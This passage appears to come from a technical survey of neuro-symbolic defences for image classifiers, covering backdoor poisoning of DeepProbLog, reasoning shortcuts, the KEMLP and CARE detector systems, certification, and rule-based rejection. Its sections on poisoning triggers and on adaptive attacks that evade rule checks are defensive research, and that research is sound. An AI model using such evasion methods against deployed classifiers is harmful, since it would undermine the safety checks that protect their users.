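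One likely explanation for the difference is that the program replaces a harder step in the digit tasks than in the leaf task. In the digit tasks, an ordinary network has to learn the operation from examples, and an attacker can exploit errors in what it learned. In the leaf task, the step from attributes to species is simple, so an exact version of it adds little, and a single wrong attribute can still change the answer.

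### Backdoors and reachability

A backdoor is a response that an attacker plants through tampered training data, such as reading a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) compared DeepProbLog with ordinary networks that had the same image encoder. The attacker added a trigger to 10% of the training images and changed their final labels, but could not alter the rules. The triggers were a small patch, a slight warping of the image, a pattern hidden in its frequencies and an artificial reflection.

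Two of the four tasks combined a picture of a digit with a known number, by addition or multiplication. In the third, the system had to name a pictured piece of clothing, given that it matched the season of a second, known item and was worn on a different part of the body. In the fourth, the system recognised 21 concepts in a traffic scene and derived which of four actions (forward, stop, left or right) a car should take.

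The protection depended almost entirely on the answer that the attacker wanted. To predict it, Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target answer t:

reachability(t) = max over concepts z of the share of inputs for which z and the known value c give t

The trigger can control which concept the network recognises, but not the known value. If the attacker wants every sum to be 9 and the trigger makes the network recognise a 4, the program answers 9 only when the known number is 5. This happens in about one case in ten, and no other digit does better. For multiplication, a target of 0 is fully reachable, because a picture recognised as 0 gives 0 whatever the other number is. A target of 13 is unreachable, since no two digits have that product. In the driving task, every concept comes from the picture, so reachability is 1 if any combination of concepts leads to the target and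 0 otherwise.

The measured success rates for the patch trigger follow these limits closely:

| Task | Target | Reachability | Success, ordinary network | Success, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 9 | 10.5% | 99.8% | 9.8% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Multiplication | 24 | 10.2% | 80.7% | 10.0% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 60.5% | 99.4% | 58.8% |
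| Driving | Forward | 100% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

Rules block an attacker's target only when it logically contradicts information the attacker cannot change. When the attacker wanted a sum of 0, the attack worked in 96.6% of cases where the known number was 0 and never otherwise. The rules do not stop the network from learning the trigger. Even when only 1% of the training images were tampered with, DeepProbLog's encoder grouped images with the trigger separately from the others.

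A low attack success rate also doesn't mean the system answers correctly. If the trigger makes the network recognise a 7 as a 0, the sum with a known 5 comes out as 5 instead of 12. The answer is wrong, but the attack counts as a failure because the attacker wanted the sum to be 0.

Corallo and colleagues separately tested attacks that count any wrong answer as a success. They relabelled each tampered example with the next answer in the list, so that a sum of 13 became 14. The network can learn this by reading every digit with a trigger as one higher, which breaks no rule of addition. The patch succeeded in 92.6% of cases against DeepProbLog and 98.4% against the ordinary network. The warping trigger succeeded in 86.4% of cases against DeepProbLog and 55.6% against the ordinary network, but on multiplication these rates were 0.6% and 83.3%. Reading a digit as one higher raises a product by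 the value of the other number, so no single misreading produces the next answer every time.

These experiments cover one neuro-symbolic system. In the arithmetic tasks, the defender had a second number that was always right. The practical equivalent is information from a separate, trusted source, such as a road map. The driving task had no such source, and the rules blocked only the contradictory action.

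### Reasoning shortcuts

In Pathfinder, the task on which Scallop did worst under attack, the model must decide whether a path connects two dots in an image. The network was supposed to output where the dots were and which pixels were connected, and the program would work out the answer from there. Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs and found that they did not match the actual dots and lines. The network had learned to switch a single reported dot on or off, always in the same area. The program used this signal to reach the right answer about as often as the ordinary network did.

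Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analyse failures called reasoning shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In a reasoning shortcut, the system gives accurate answers using concepts that do not mean what the rules assume.

Shortcuts can arise even when every rule and every label is correct. Suppose a system learns to read digits from pairs of pictures labelled only with their sum, and the training data contains four kinds of pair:

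| Pair | Sum | Intended reading | Shortcut reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 |
| 1 and 6 | 7 | 1 + 6 | 2 + 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 2 + 5 | 3 + 4 |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 2 + 6 | 3 + 5 |

The shortcut reads 1 as 2, 2 as 3, 5 as 4 and 6 as 5. It still gets every training sum right, so the training loss is as low as with the intended reading. The error appears only on new combinations, such as 1 and 2, which give 5 instead of 3, and 5 and 6, which give 9 instead of 11. Seven consistent ways of reading the four digits fit the training data, and six of them are wrong. *On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem of Marconato and colleagues that the number of such equally good solutions grows with the number of concept combinations that each training label allows.

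The most direct remedy is more varied training data. Adding just one kind of pair, two 1s with the sum 2, would force the network to read 1 correctly, and the other sums would then determine the remaining digits. But an engineer has to know which combinations are missing, and some may be very rare.

Another remedy is to require a second network to redraw the pictures from the recognised concepts. This prevents the system from merging different digits into one. In the example, it rules out only one of the six wrong solutions, the one that reads both 1 and 5 as 3. The others, including the shortcut in the table, give each digit its own wrong name, so the second network can still redraw it. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limitations of this remedy and of labelling the concepts directly.

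Clipper, a method by Naik and colleagues, reduces the ambiguity by comparing pictures. A sum of 8 allows nine pairs of digits. If the first picture closely resembles one from a pair with a sum of 2, it must show a 0, 1 or 2, and only three pairs remain. Clipper improved accuracy by up to 53% on 16 benchmarks. It depends on an encoder that places pictures of the same digit close together, so it can discard the correct pair if the encoder confuses two digits. It also cannot remove the shortcut in the table, because that reading is possible in every pair and so never conflicts with a similar picture.

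Concept labels are the most reliable of these remedies because they specify what each concept should mean. In the example, labelling a few pictures of the digit 1 would be enough to determine the meaning of every digit concept. If the data also contained the digits 3, 4, 7 and 8, but never in a pair with the first four, determining their meanings would take at least one more label. For a driving system with 21 concepts, annotators might have to label all 21 in many scenes, which would give up one of the main advantages of these systems, their ability to learn concepts from final answers alone. Concept labels also give an attacker more to tamper with. Corallo and colleagues point out that an attacker who could poison both the concepts and the final answers might get past the reasoning step with examples that are false but logically consistent.

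## Correcting a prediction with related detectors

If a system derives its answer only from recognised concepts, one wrong concept can make the answer wrong. The Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP), a road-sign system that Gürel and colleagues built in 2021, instead keeps an ordinary classifier and adds auxiliary detectors, which recognise related properties and can override the classifier's prediction.

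### Permissive and preventative detectors

KEMLP combines a main classifier with two kinds of detector. A permissive detector looks for a feature that is sufficient for a label. For example, only the stop sign is octagonal among the 12 types of German sign used in the experiments, so an octagon in this set implies a stop sign. A preventative detector looks for a feature that is necessary for a label. The octagon is also an example of this, because a stop sign must be octagonal.

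Let o be the system's final answer, 1 for "stop" and 0 for "not stop". Each rule has a weight, and so does agreement with the main model. The system adds up, for each possible answer, the weights of everything that would hold if that answer were true:

P(o) ∝ exp( b(o) + w(main) · T(o = main model's answer) + Σ w(i) · T(detector i → o) + Σ w(j) · T(o → detector j) )

T is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first sum covers the permissive detectors, and the second covers the preventative ones. The term b(o) accounts for how common each answer is.

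Suppose an attacker has altered a speed-limit sign so that the main model labels it "stop". The main model has a weight of 2, and b is zero. Two preventative detectors, each with a weight of 1.5, check for an octagonal outline and the word "STOP". If neither feature is detected, "stop" gets a score of 2, from the main model alone. "Not stop" gets 3 from the two detectors, because rules such as "if stop, then octagon" are true of any sign that is not a stop sign. The probability of "stop" is then e² / (e² + e³), or 0.27, so the system rejects the label.

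| Preventative detectors | Total for "stop" | Total for "not stop" | P(stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both deny their feature | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |
| The attacker fools one | 3.5 | 3 | 0.62 |
| The attacker fools both | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |

A fooled detector adds the same weight to both answers, so it no longer counts against "stop" but does not count in its favour either. With both fooled, the result is the 0.88 that the main model would give on its own. The odds make this easier to see:

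ln( P(stop) / P(not stop) ) = b ± w(main) + weights of permissive detectors that respond − weights of preventative detectors that do not

Preventative detectors can therefore only lower a label's probability, and permissive detectors can only raise it. The sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues makes the main model label a real stop sign "speed limit", so correcting it requires a permissive detector. The main model's answer contributes −2 to the total for "stop". If an octagon detector with a weight of 3 responds, the total becomes 1 and the probability of "stop" recovers to 0.73.

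### Learning the weights

Gürel and colleagues choose the weights by maximum likelihood, which means that they look for the values that make the true labels of the training images most probable. If the detectors err independently, each detector's best weight depends on just two numbers, its truth rate α and its false rate ε. (This ε has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) For the preventative octagon detector, α is the share of other signs on which it finds no octagon, and ε is the share of stop signs on which it finds none. The weight is

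w = ln( α(1 − ε) / ((1 − α)ε) )

A detector with α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3 gets a weight of 2.23. Reducing ε to 0.05 raises the weight to 4.33. An attack can worsen both rates, and the researchers prove that the best weight is at least the value this formula gives for the lowest α and the highest ε. The best weight for a mediocre detector can therefore be substantial if attacks barely affect it.

The main model is almost always right on clean training images, so maximum likelihood would give it a weight so large that the detectors could never override it. The researchers therefore change its prediction at random in a share β of the training examples, where β in effect represents how often the engineer expects an attack. If each change replaces the predicted sign with one of the 11 others, the best weight for an otherwise perfect main model is about 3.8 at β = 0.2 and 1.0 at β = 0.8.

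### How accuracy grows with the number of detectors

In the simplest case that the researchers analyse, clean and attacked images are equally common, and the main model is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. Its answer is then no better than a coin toss, so its best weight is zero and the detectors decide alone. There are n permissive and n preventative detectors, all with the same α and ε, whether or not the image has been attacked. For a real stop sign, the system is right if more permissive detectors respond than preventative detectors wrongly deny their feature. On average the lead is n(α − ε). The published bound is

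accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

For α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, this gives 0.918 with five detectors of each kind and 0.993 with ten.

The bound contains a slip. Its proof uses an inequality that depends on how many independent detectors contribute, and it counts n of them although there are 2n. Correcting the count halves the exponent, to 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²). The exact accuracy, which follows from the binomial distribution, shows that the correction matters:

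| Detectors of each kind | Published bound | Corrected bound | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 71.3% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

With ten detectors of each kind, the published lower bound on accuracy is slightly higher than the accuracy itself. The main conclusion still holds because the error shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Another theorem in the paper gives a condition under which KEMLP is guaranteed to outperform its main model. For the same rates, the condition first holds with 14 detectors of each kind, although a single pair would raise accuracy from 50% to 75%. The road-sign system has one permissive and one preventative rule per label, too few for the theorem to guarantee an improvement, so the evidence for that system comes from experiments.

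### Errors that detectors share

All of these calculations assume that the detectors err independently given the true class. Among attacked stop signs, a failure of one detector must not make a failure of another more likely. If an attack fools each of two detectors on 20% of the images, it fools both on only 4% when the failures are independent, but on 20% when they occur on the same images. In the second case, the false "stop" in the example goes straight from 0.27 to 0.88. Adding detectors does not help against shared failures. If one image in ten misleads every detector, accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

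KEMLP's detectors all depend on an algorithm called GrabCut to separate the sign from its background, so a bad separation can spoil every detector's input. The border detectors then use only the border pixels, and the content detectors use only the contours of what is inside. For the stop sign, the permissive and preventative detectors both check whether the same pixels form an octagon, so if one is wrong about an image, the other is likely to be wrong too.

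Maximum likelihood can partly compensate for this, because it lowers the weights of detectors that merely repeat each other in the training data. But the simulated attacks in KEMLP's training change only the main model's answer, so the weights cannot reflect how the detectors fail together under a real attack.

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later system of the same type, gives some direct evidence on how errors spread between detectors. The researchers attacked one network at a time, either the animal classifier or one of 11 attribute detectors, and tested the altered animal photographs on the others. Each attack affected only a few other networks, probably because the detectors rely on different features. In one example, however, an attack that changed "dolphin" to "panda" also misled the detectors for spots and paws. Dolphins have no paws, so the error in the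 paw detector supported the false label. The detectors for flippers and swimming still worked, and the system recovered the right answer.

Ordinary bad weather also tests the assumption, because it affects the whole picture. Natural fog reduced the accuracy of KEMLP's main model to 76.23%, and the detectors raised it only to 78.14%. When the researchers instead optimised artificial fog to mislead the main model, the detectors raised accuracy from 59.65% to 76.95%. The two fogs differed in strength, and the system used different weights, so the comparison is only suggestive. But shared errors would explain the smaller gain in natural fog, which hides the outline and the lettering along with everything else.

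The bound that Chen and Zhao proved for neural probabilistic circuits avoids this problem. It requires independence only for a given image, so it still holds if one alteration causes errors in several detectors. However, it does not guarantee that accuracy keeps rising as detectors are added.

### Results on road signs

The full system has 19 models, including the main model. Gürel and colleagues trained the permissive detectors to respond only when the evidence was strong, by penalising false alarms more heavily than misses. For the preventative detectors, they penalised misses more heavily, so that these detectors rarely overlook a feature that is present. The test set had 3,888 images of 32 × 32 pixels.

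The table compares two main models, an ordinary network and one adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255.

| Test | Ordinary network | With detectors | Adversarially trained network | With detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.38% | 98.28% | 93.72% | 96.79% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 90% |
| L∞ attack, budget 8 | 43.13% | 71.76% | 71.76% | 81.58% |
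| L∞ attack, budget 32 | 3.63% | 26.13% | 13.01% | 30.61% |
| Natural fog | 76.23% | 78.14% | 59.05% | 67.41% |
| Changed contrast | 57.61% | 72.43% | 31.97% | 66.69% |

The detectors lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images by about one percentage point and helped in every other test. For the adversarially trained network, they also restored about half of the accuracy on unaltered images that it had lost through that training. The method's most attractive property is the breadth of these gains, since adversarial training at a budget of 8 protects well against attacks of that kind but makes the network much worse in fog or poor contrast.

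The sticker result is less certain than it looks because the test used only 40 images of American stop signs, and the researchers pasted the stickers on digitally instead of photographing altered signs. The increase from 5% to 87.5% means that 35 images were classified correctly instead of 2, and a 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from roughly 74% to 95%. A defence without any rules, which trains the network on images with small adversarial patches pasted over them, did just as well. It classified 36 of the 40 signs correctly on its own. But that network's accuracy under the L∞ attack with budget 8 was only 28.76%, and adding the detectors raised it to 67.98%.

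### Attacks aimed only at the main model

In the white-box tests, where the attacker knows a model's weights, the attack used the main model's gradients and ignored the detectors. The results therefore measure how well the detectors correct errors when the attacker is not trying to fool them too. Gürel and colleagues point out that parts of KEMLP are not differentiable, which rules out a standard gradient attack on the whole system. An attacker could still try a search without gradients or replace GrabCut with a smooth approximation.

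This also makes some comparisons in the table uneven. At budget 8, the ordinary network with detectors and the adversarially trained network without them both have 71.76% accuracy. But the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network and only partial access to the network with detectors.

The researchers came closest to attacking all of KEMLP when they trained a single network to imitate it, attacked that network and tested the altered images on the real system. At budget 8, the detectors raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 60.52% to 76.18%. They raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.11% to 89.40%, a much smaller gain than before. For networks trained at budgets of 16 and 32, the detectors slightly reduced accuracy when the attack used a budget of 32. Attacks on an imitation are weaker than direct ones, as the higher starting accuracies show,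 so these tests can't establish how the system would perform against an attacker who knows all of it.

The choice of β probably also enlarges the reported gains. The researchers tried 11 values from 0 to 1 and reported the best results for each set of tests, using 0.4 for the stickers, 0.8 for the white-box L∞ attacks, and 0.2 for the natural corruptions and the attacks on imitations. An engineer has to pick one value before knowing what will go wrong. The selection doesn't account for all of the gains, because the researchers still report consistent improvements across 46 attacks and corruptions with β fixed at 0.5. The published clean accuracies are also identical at β = 0.2 and β = 0.8 for all seven main models they tested. Different weights would normally change at least some of these figures, so the clean accuracy of 98.28% may not belong to the same version of the system as the 71.76%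 under attack.

Finally, the method requires someone to write the rules. Gürel and colleagues used only 12 of the 43 sign types in the German dataset because building detectors and rules for all 43 would have taken too much engineering work. Using fewer sign types also makes the rules simpler, since fewer signs share a border or a symbol.

### Certifying detectors and rules together

A proof that covers every permitted alteration would hold whichever model an attacker targets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) analyses the problem of finding such a proof for systems with a sensing part of neural networks and a reasoning part that applies the rules.

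One way to construct such a proof is to bound each network's output and then work out the worst result that the rules could produce from outputs within those bounds. Suppose that, whatever an attacker does to a certain speed-limit sign within the budget, the classifier's probability a for "stop" is at most 0.70 and the detector's probability b for "octagon" is at most 0.20. The classifier alone could mislabel this sign. Now apply the octagon rule as a semantic probabilistic layer would:

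P(stop) = ab / (1 − a(1 − b))

This increases with both a and b, so the worst case is 0.14 / 0.44, or 0.32. No permitted alteration can make the combined system prefer "stop". If b could reach 0.60, the worst case would be 0.58 and the proof would fail.

The calculation assumes that both outputs take their worst values at once, so it remains valid if a single alteration misleads both networks. It may be too pessimistic, since there may be no single alteration that produces both worst values. The worst case also becomes difficult to find when there are many connected rules. The paper proves that certifying the reasoning part is computationally hard in general, and specifically for Markov logic networks and Bayesian networks, two standard ways of combining rules with probabilities. In its experiments, systems with rules had much higher certified robustness than single networks.

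### Certifying the system as a whole

CARE uses a Markov logic network, in which the probability of any combination of answers is proportional to the exponential of the total weight of the rules it satisfies. KEMLP uses a similar formula but takes the detectors' outputs as given, so it only has to compare the possible labels. CARE treats the detectors' answers as uncertain too, so the rules can correct a detector as well as the classifier.

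This makes exact calculation impossible for large problems. The animal dataset, Animals with Attributes 2, has 50 animals, 85 attributes such as "furry", and 28 broader groups such as "big cat". Even if exactly one animal is present, there are about 5 × 10³⁵ combinations. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the result by training a graph convolutional network, which passes information between properties that occur in the same rule. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of links between properties. Training alternates between fitting this network to the current rule weights and adjusting those weights.

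For the proof, they treat the classifier, the detectors and the approximate reasoning as one function and apply randomised smoothing. The procedure adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the whole system on each copy and takes the most common answer. If statistics show that this answer has a probability of at least p under such noise, where p is above one half, then no alteration smaller than

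R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in L2 distance can change it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 1.16.

The proof covers an alteration's effects on all the detectors, so they don't need to be independent. The researchers set its chance of error at 0.1% per image. The proof guarantees only that the final answer stays the same. That answer can still break the rules, because the reasoning network only approximates them.

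The table gives certified accuracy at one radius for each dataset. A multi-task network learns the same extra labels as CARE's detectors but does not use the rules.

| Dataset | Radius | Best method without extra labels | Multi-task network | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | L2, 2.0 | 36.0% | 34.0% | 61.8% |
| Pictures of 50 known words | L2, 0.5 | 24.8% | 11.8% | 73.6% |
| German road signs | L2, 0.4 | 83.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
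| Malicious PDF files | 7 changed features | 22.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The gains are large where the rules provide a lot of redundant information. Each of the 50 words has five letters, and any three of those letters identify it, so the rules can correct two misread letters. The researchers also attacked the word and letter networks together and report that CARE remained much more robust than the other methods. On PDF files, nearly all of the gain comes from the extra labels, since the multi-task network does almost as well without rules.

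Certified accuracy on the animal photographs rose steadily with the number of attribute detectors. At radius 2.0, it was 22.8% for a basic smoothed classifier, 29.2% with 10 detectors, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all 85. Increasing an ordinary ensemble from 3 to 30 animal classifiers added only one or two percentage points at a lower noise level. Adding detectors for different attributes therefore improved accuracy far more than adding classifiers that all predict the animal.

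However, this benefit comes mostly from the detectors helping the system to recognise animals through the noise that the proof requires, which has little to do with attacks. With the strongest noise, one version of CARE had an accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero, where the image is not altered, compared with 54.0% for the same classifier without detectors, an advantage of 31 points. At radius 2.0, the accuracies were 61.8% and 36.0%, an advantage of 26 points.

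To separate the rules' contribution from the detectors', Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning network with a simple linear classifier that received all the same outputs. Accuracy dropped sharply. But at the lowest noise level, the results for one version of this test match the multi-task network's in every column, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

On the 12 types of road sign that Gürel and colleagues had chosen, CARE led the best alternative by at most 1.4 percentage points at any radius. The 1.1-point lead in the table amounts to about five of the 486 test images. KEMLP had gained 29 points on the same types of sign, probably mainly because the attacker in that test ignored the detectors. The two results also cover different alterations. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of 1.74, beyond the largest radius of 1.2 that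 Zhang and colleagues report. Certified accuracy is also only a lower limit, so the true gain could be larger.

The proofs require a lot of computation. For the animal photographs, each noisy copy passes through the main classifier and at least 85 detectors, all of them ResNet-50 networks. The procedure uses 10,000 copies, so one photograph requires at least 860,000 network evaluations. At a thousand evaluations per second, this would take at least 14 minutes. For the other datasets, the networks are much smaller, but the procedure uses 100,000 copies. Using fewer copies would save time but reduce the radius that the system can certify. Even if all 10,000 copies produce the same answer, the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ.

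### Certified sets of labels

A system can also certify a set of possible labels when the evidence doesn't support a single one. *COLEP* (2024) combines rules with conformal prediction, a method that returns enough labels to include the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. If the correct label had a probability of at least 0.4 in 90% of held-out examples, the system returns every label with a probability of 0.4 or more. Without an attack, this set should contain the true label about 90% of the time, but an attacker can push the true label's probability below 0.4.

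COLEP corrects the probability of each label with rules, which it represents as probabilistic circuits. It then computes a lower and an upper limit for each corrected probability over all alterations within the budget. If the system keeps every label whose upper limit reaches the threshold, the 90% guarantee also holds under attack. The rules help by bringing the two limits closer together. In the speed-limit example, the classifier alone could give "stop" a probability of up to 0.70, which would keep it in the set. The octagon rule lowers this limit to 0.32, which removes "stop" from the set.

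As with semantic probabilistic layers, the computation required depends on how compactly the rules can be compiled. The guarantee is an average over many images, so the set can miss the correct label more often for one type of sign than for another. A set that always contained every label would also satisfy the guarantee, so the size of the sets matters as much as their coverage. As the attack budget grows, the limits widen and more labels stay in the set, until the system effectively gives no answer.

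## Rejecting predictions that break the rules

A system can also refuse to answer when its outputs contradict each other. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues developed this idea in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (2022) for networks that give each label its own sigmoid, so that an image can have several labels or none. They train the network with a penalty for breaking rules about the labels, compute the same penalty for every new image, and reject the image if the penalty exceeds a threshold τ. The method needs no examples of attacks, and the check adds almost no computation because it uses outputs the network already produces.

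### Scoring a prediction

Their introductory example has four labels (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) and four rules. Let c, a, m and v be the network's probabilities for the labels. With the product t-norm, each rule becomes a penalty between 0 and 1. The table applies the penalties to three invented predictions:

- a photograph of a cat, with c = 0.9, a = 0.95, m = 0.02 and v = 0.05
- a motorbike that an attacker has altered to look like a cat to the network, with c = 0.9, a = 0.1, m = 0.05 and v = 0.8
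- an animal that an attacker has hidden, so that all four probabilities are 0.05

| Rule | Penalty | Cat | Altered motorbike | Hidden animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is an animal | c(1 − a) | 0.045 | 0.810 | 0.048 |
| A motorbike is a vehicle | m(1 − v) | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| A vehicle is not an animal | v · a | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| At least one label applies | (1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − v) | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.815 |
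| Total | | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With a threshold τ of 0.3, the system would accept the cat and reject the other two. Melacci and colleagues choose τ so that the system rejects about 10% of the ordinary images in a validation set. With 1,000 validation images, they would set τ so that 100 of the penalties exceed it.

The attacker cannot repair the second prediction by changing "animal" alone. The first and third penalties add up to c(1 − a) + v · a, which lies between c and v. With "cat" at 0.9 and "vehicle" at 0.8, the total is at least 0.8. To pass the check, the attacker has to raise "cat" and "animal" and lower "vehicle" with a single alteration.

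The fourth rule is needed because a network can satisfy the other three by predicting nothing, a form of the implication bias described earlier. Without this rule, the hidden animal would score 0.10 and the real cat 0.11, so no threshold could reject the first and accept the second. Melacci and colleagues recommend larger weights for rules that require some label to be active. In their experiments, they give a weight of 10 to the rule that the main labels exclude each other or that at least one applies, and a weight of 1 to every other rule. For a similar reason, Dankworth and colleagues do not use rule compliance as a main measure of their networks, since a network that relies on a spurious cue and never predicts the concepts in the rules can comply with them.

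### Why the network must be able to break the rules

Rejection depends on the gap that a training penalty leaves, since the network can still break the rules away from the training images. Melacci and colleagues describe this gap by comparing two averages:

ζ = | average penalty at points spread around the data − average penalty on the training data |

If ζ is close to zero, they call the network's outputs strongly paired. The outputs for an altered image then tend to look as coherent as those for an ordinary one, so the threshold cannot separate the two. But if the average penalty is 0.1 on the training data and 0.9 around it, the threshold works well. Networks often stay confident far from their training data, so an altered image can easily end up where "cat" and "vehicle" both have high probabilities.

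Hard constraints remove this signal, as the hierarchy layer of Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz did for the altered lorry. For the altered motorbike, the layer would raise "animal" to 0.9, which would reduce the first penalty from 0.81 to 0.09. It keeps that penalty at or below 0.25 for any input. The third penalty would rise to 0.72 and still expose the attack, but only because the layer does not enforce the third rule. A soft constraint can therefore detect more than a hard one, so the engineer has to choose between guaranteeing consistent outputs and using inconsistency as a warning.

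Outputs can also become paired without a hard constraint. In CIFAR-100, each of the 100 classes belongs to one of 20 broader classes. Melacci and colleagues found that altered images often got a wrong class together with its matching broader class, such as "rose" with "flowers", so the prediction broke no rule.

### Data and attacks

The experiments used three image datasets. Only 30% of the training images had labels, and in two of the datasets most of the labels were missing even for those images.

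| Dataset | Labels | Main labels | Missing labels per labelled image | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 33 | 7 species | 90% | An animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird |
| CIFAR-100 | 120 | 100 classes | 0% | A shark is a fish |
| PASCAL-Part | 64 | 20 objects | 70% | A motorbike shows a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle |

The rule about flying and laying eggs is false for insects, but it holds for the seven species in the dataset. The researchers started from a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet and retrained either its last layer alone or its last convolutional layer as well. The ANIMALS photographs also come from ImageNet, which may help explain why clean accuracy on that dataset is close to 99%.

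Their attack looks for the correct label p with the lowest logit and the wrong label n with the highest logit, since these are the easiest to change. It then searches for an altered image x′ that solves

minimise max(z(p), −κ) − min(z(n), κ) + α · penalty(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ < ε

where z is a logit. The limit κ stops the attack from spending effort on a label that it has already changed, and the search then moves to the next label. With α = 0, the attack ignores the rules. With α above 0, it becomes the multi-label knowledge-driven attack, an adaptive attack that looks for a wrong answer with a low penalty.

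In one example, both versions of the attack, with a budget of ε = 1, made the network label a photograph of an albatross as an ostrich. The version that ignored the rules raised the penalty above τ, so the system rejected the image. The adaptive version also raised the penalty at first, but then brought it back below τ while keeping the label "ostrich".

### Results

The table gives accuracy on the main labels for the network with two retrained layers. In the transfer tests, the attacker had no access to the network and attacked a copy trained on different data. APGD-CE is a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and does not account for the rules. The perturbation budget was 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100.

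| Test | Ordinary network | Rules in training | Rejection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS, unaltered | 98.6% | 99.1% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| ANIMALS, transfer, α = 0 | 51.2% | 76.7% | 88.9% | 98.3% |
| ANIMALS, transfer, APGD-CE | 47.2% | 57.5% | 66.9% | 82.2% |
| ANIMALS, adaptive attack | 25.6% | 31.7% | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 59.4% | 60.0% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer, α = 0 | 48.4% | 51.6% | 55.1% | 60.2% |
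| CIFAR-100, adaptive attack | 29.0% | 31.4% | 31.1% | 37.6% |

Rejection scores very well when the attacker ignores the rules, especially on ANIMALS, but the rows for unaltered and attacked images are scored differently. A rejected image counts as an error if it is unaltered and as a success if an attacker has altered it, so a system that rejected everything would score 100% in every attack. This is how a system can be 93.2% accurate on ordinary photographs and 98.3% accurate under attack.

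A fairer baseline is to reject one image in ten at random, which would turn about a tenth of the errors under attack into successes. For the adaptive attack on the rule-trained networks, this would add about 7 percentage points on either dataset. Checking the rules added 29 points on ANIMALS but only 6 on CIFAR-100, so the check detects many adaptive attacks on ANIMALS but does no better than chance on CIFAR-100. This fits the pairing explanation, because the CIFAR-100 rules only connect each class to its broader class, while the ANIMALS rules connect species to many visible features.

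On PASCAL-Part, rejection also helped against attacks that ignored the rules, but it worked better with networks trained without rules. Melacci and colleagues attribute this difference to small parts, such as headlights, that are hard to recognise. False detections of these parts interfere with training on the rules.

Imperfect rules made the check less effective but still useful. On ANIMALS, removing the rules about mammals and birds reduced the protection against transferred attacks, though rejection still improved accuracy. The same was true after the researchers added four false rules, such as "anything that flies is a mammal", because the score adds up the violations of all the rules, including the correct ones. Loosening four conclusions, for example from "zebra" to "zebra or tiger", did the most harm.

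### The cost of refusing ordinary inputs

On unaltered ANIMALS photographs, rejection lowered the rule-trained network's accuracy from 99.1% to 93.2%, so the system rejected about 6% of the images it would have classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by only about 3 points, partly because the network would have misclassified many of the rejected images anyway.

Attacks are usually rare, so wrongly rejecting ordinary photographs is a bigger problem than it appears from these figures. Suppose a system receives 10,000 photographs a day, ten of which an attacker has altered. If it rejects 10% of the ordinary photographs and all ten altered ones, it produces 1,009 rejections, and only about 1% of them are attacks. A person reviewing them would soon expect every rejection to be a mistake. A higher τ reduces the number of false rejections but lets more attacks through. The researchers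 tested values of τ from 100,000 times smaller than the one they chose to 100,000 times larger, and found that their choice was a reasonable compromise on ANIMALS.

### How far the adaptive attack defeats the defence

When the attacker knew both the rules and the network, accuracy on ANIMALS fell from 98.3% to 60.7% at the same budget. With a large enough budget, this adaptive attack always evades detection. Below that budget, it needed larger alterations to lower the rule-trained network's accuracy as much as the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-100, the rule-trained network had this advantage only at small budgets.

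Even 60.7% may be too high, because the adaptive attack was not always the strongest one tested. For the rule-trained ANIMALS network with only its last layer retrained, accuracy with rejection was 56.8% under the adaptive attack but 47.8% under APGD-CE, even though APGD-CE ignored the rules. APGD-CE restarts its search several times and produces errors so confident that all the related labels change together. An attack that combined this search with the rule penalty would probably reduce accuracy more than either attack alone.

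### Whether attackers know the rules

Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers will often not have the rules, and leave open how hard it would be to infer them. Sotgiu (2023), one of the researchers, repeats this point in the thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* and adds that the defence helps against adaptive attackers only when the alterations are small.

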